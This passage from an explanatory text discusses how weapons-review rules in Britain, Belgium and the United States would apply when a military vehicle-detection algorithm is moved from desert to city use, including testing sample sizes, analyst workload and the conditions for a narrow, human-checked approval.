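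Whether the move requires a new review depends on the wording of the rule. Britain's rule would require one because the use has changed, provided Britain counts the detector as something it has to review. Belgium's might not, since the software still does the same job of finding military vehicles. Buchan's test could be argued either way, because the effect on civilians looks material but his examples depend on what a system does rather than where it operates.

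In the United States, the requirements would depend on how the detector was used. If it ran on an armed drone that attacked by itself, the new algorithm and the new surroundings would probably require another senior review. If an operator selected each target, the directive would still require testing and a legal review of the modification. If the detector only sent flags to analysts, the directive would apparently require nothing.

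The original conditions protect better than any of these rules if someone enforces them. The approval covered open desert, so using the detector in a city would breach it regardless of the new version's test scores. The commander would have to ask for a new review or stop using the tool.

For that review, the lawyers would need evidence from cities. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 independent civilian vehicles, which testers could film in any similar city. Measuring 90% recall to within five percentage points takes only about 140 military vehicles, but images of enemy vehicles parked among apartment blocks may not exist before the battle. Testers could use their own army's vehicles or synthetic images instead. The lawyers would have to decide how far to trust the result.

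The reviewers would also have to examine the analysts' work. If a second source let the analysts reject nine in ten false flags without rejecting any correct ones, the approved list would contain 90 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. Giving each flag five minutes would take three analysts instead of one. The law does not specify whether 20 wrong entries in 110 are too many for a list that people will check again before an attack, though most lawyers would probably say they are far too many for a list that goes straight to the drone crews.

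The reviewers could reasonably approve the new version for finding places to look, and forbid commanders to attack any vehicle until a person had identified it from evidence the detector had not used. They could also require a new review when the army next retrains the model or when its analysts start rejecting far fewer flags than expected. This approval would cover one version in one city with a stated number of staff. It would be much narrower than the general clearance an army can give a rifle, and the lawyers would have to renew it far more often.
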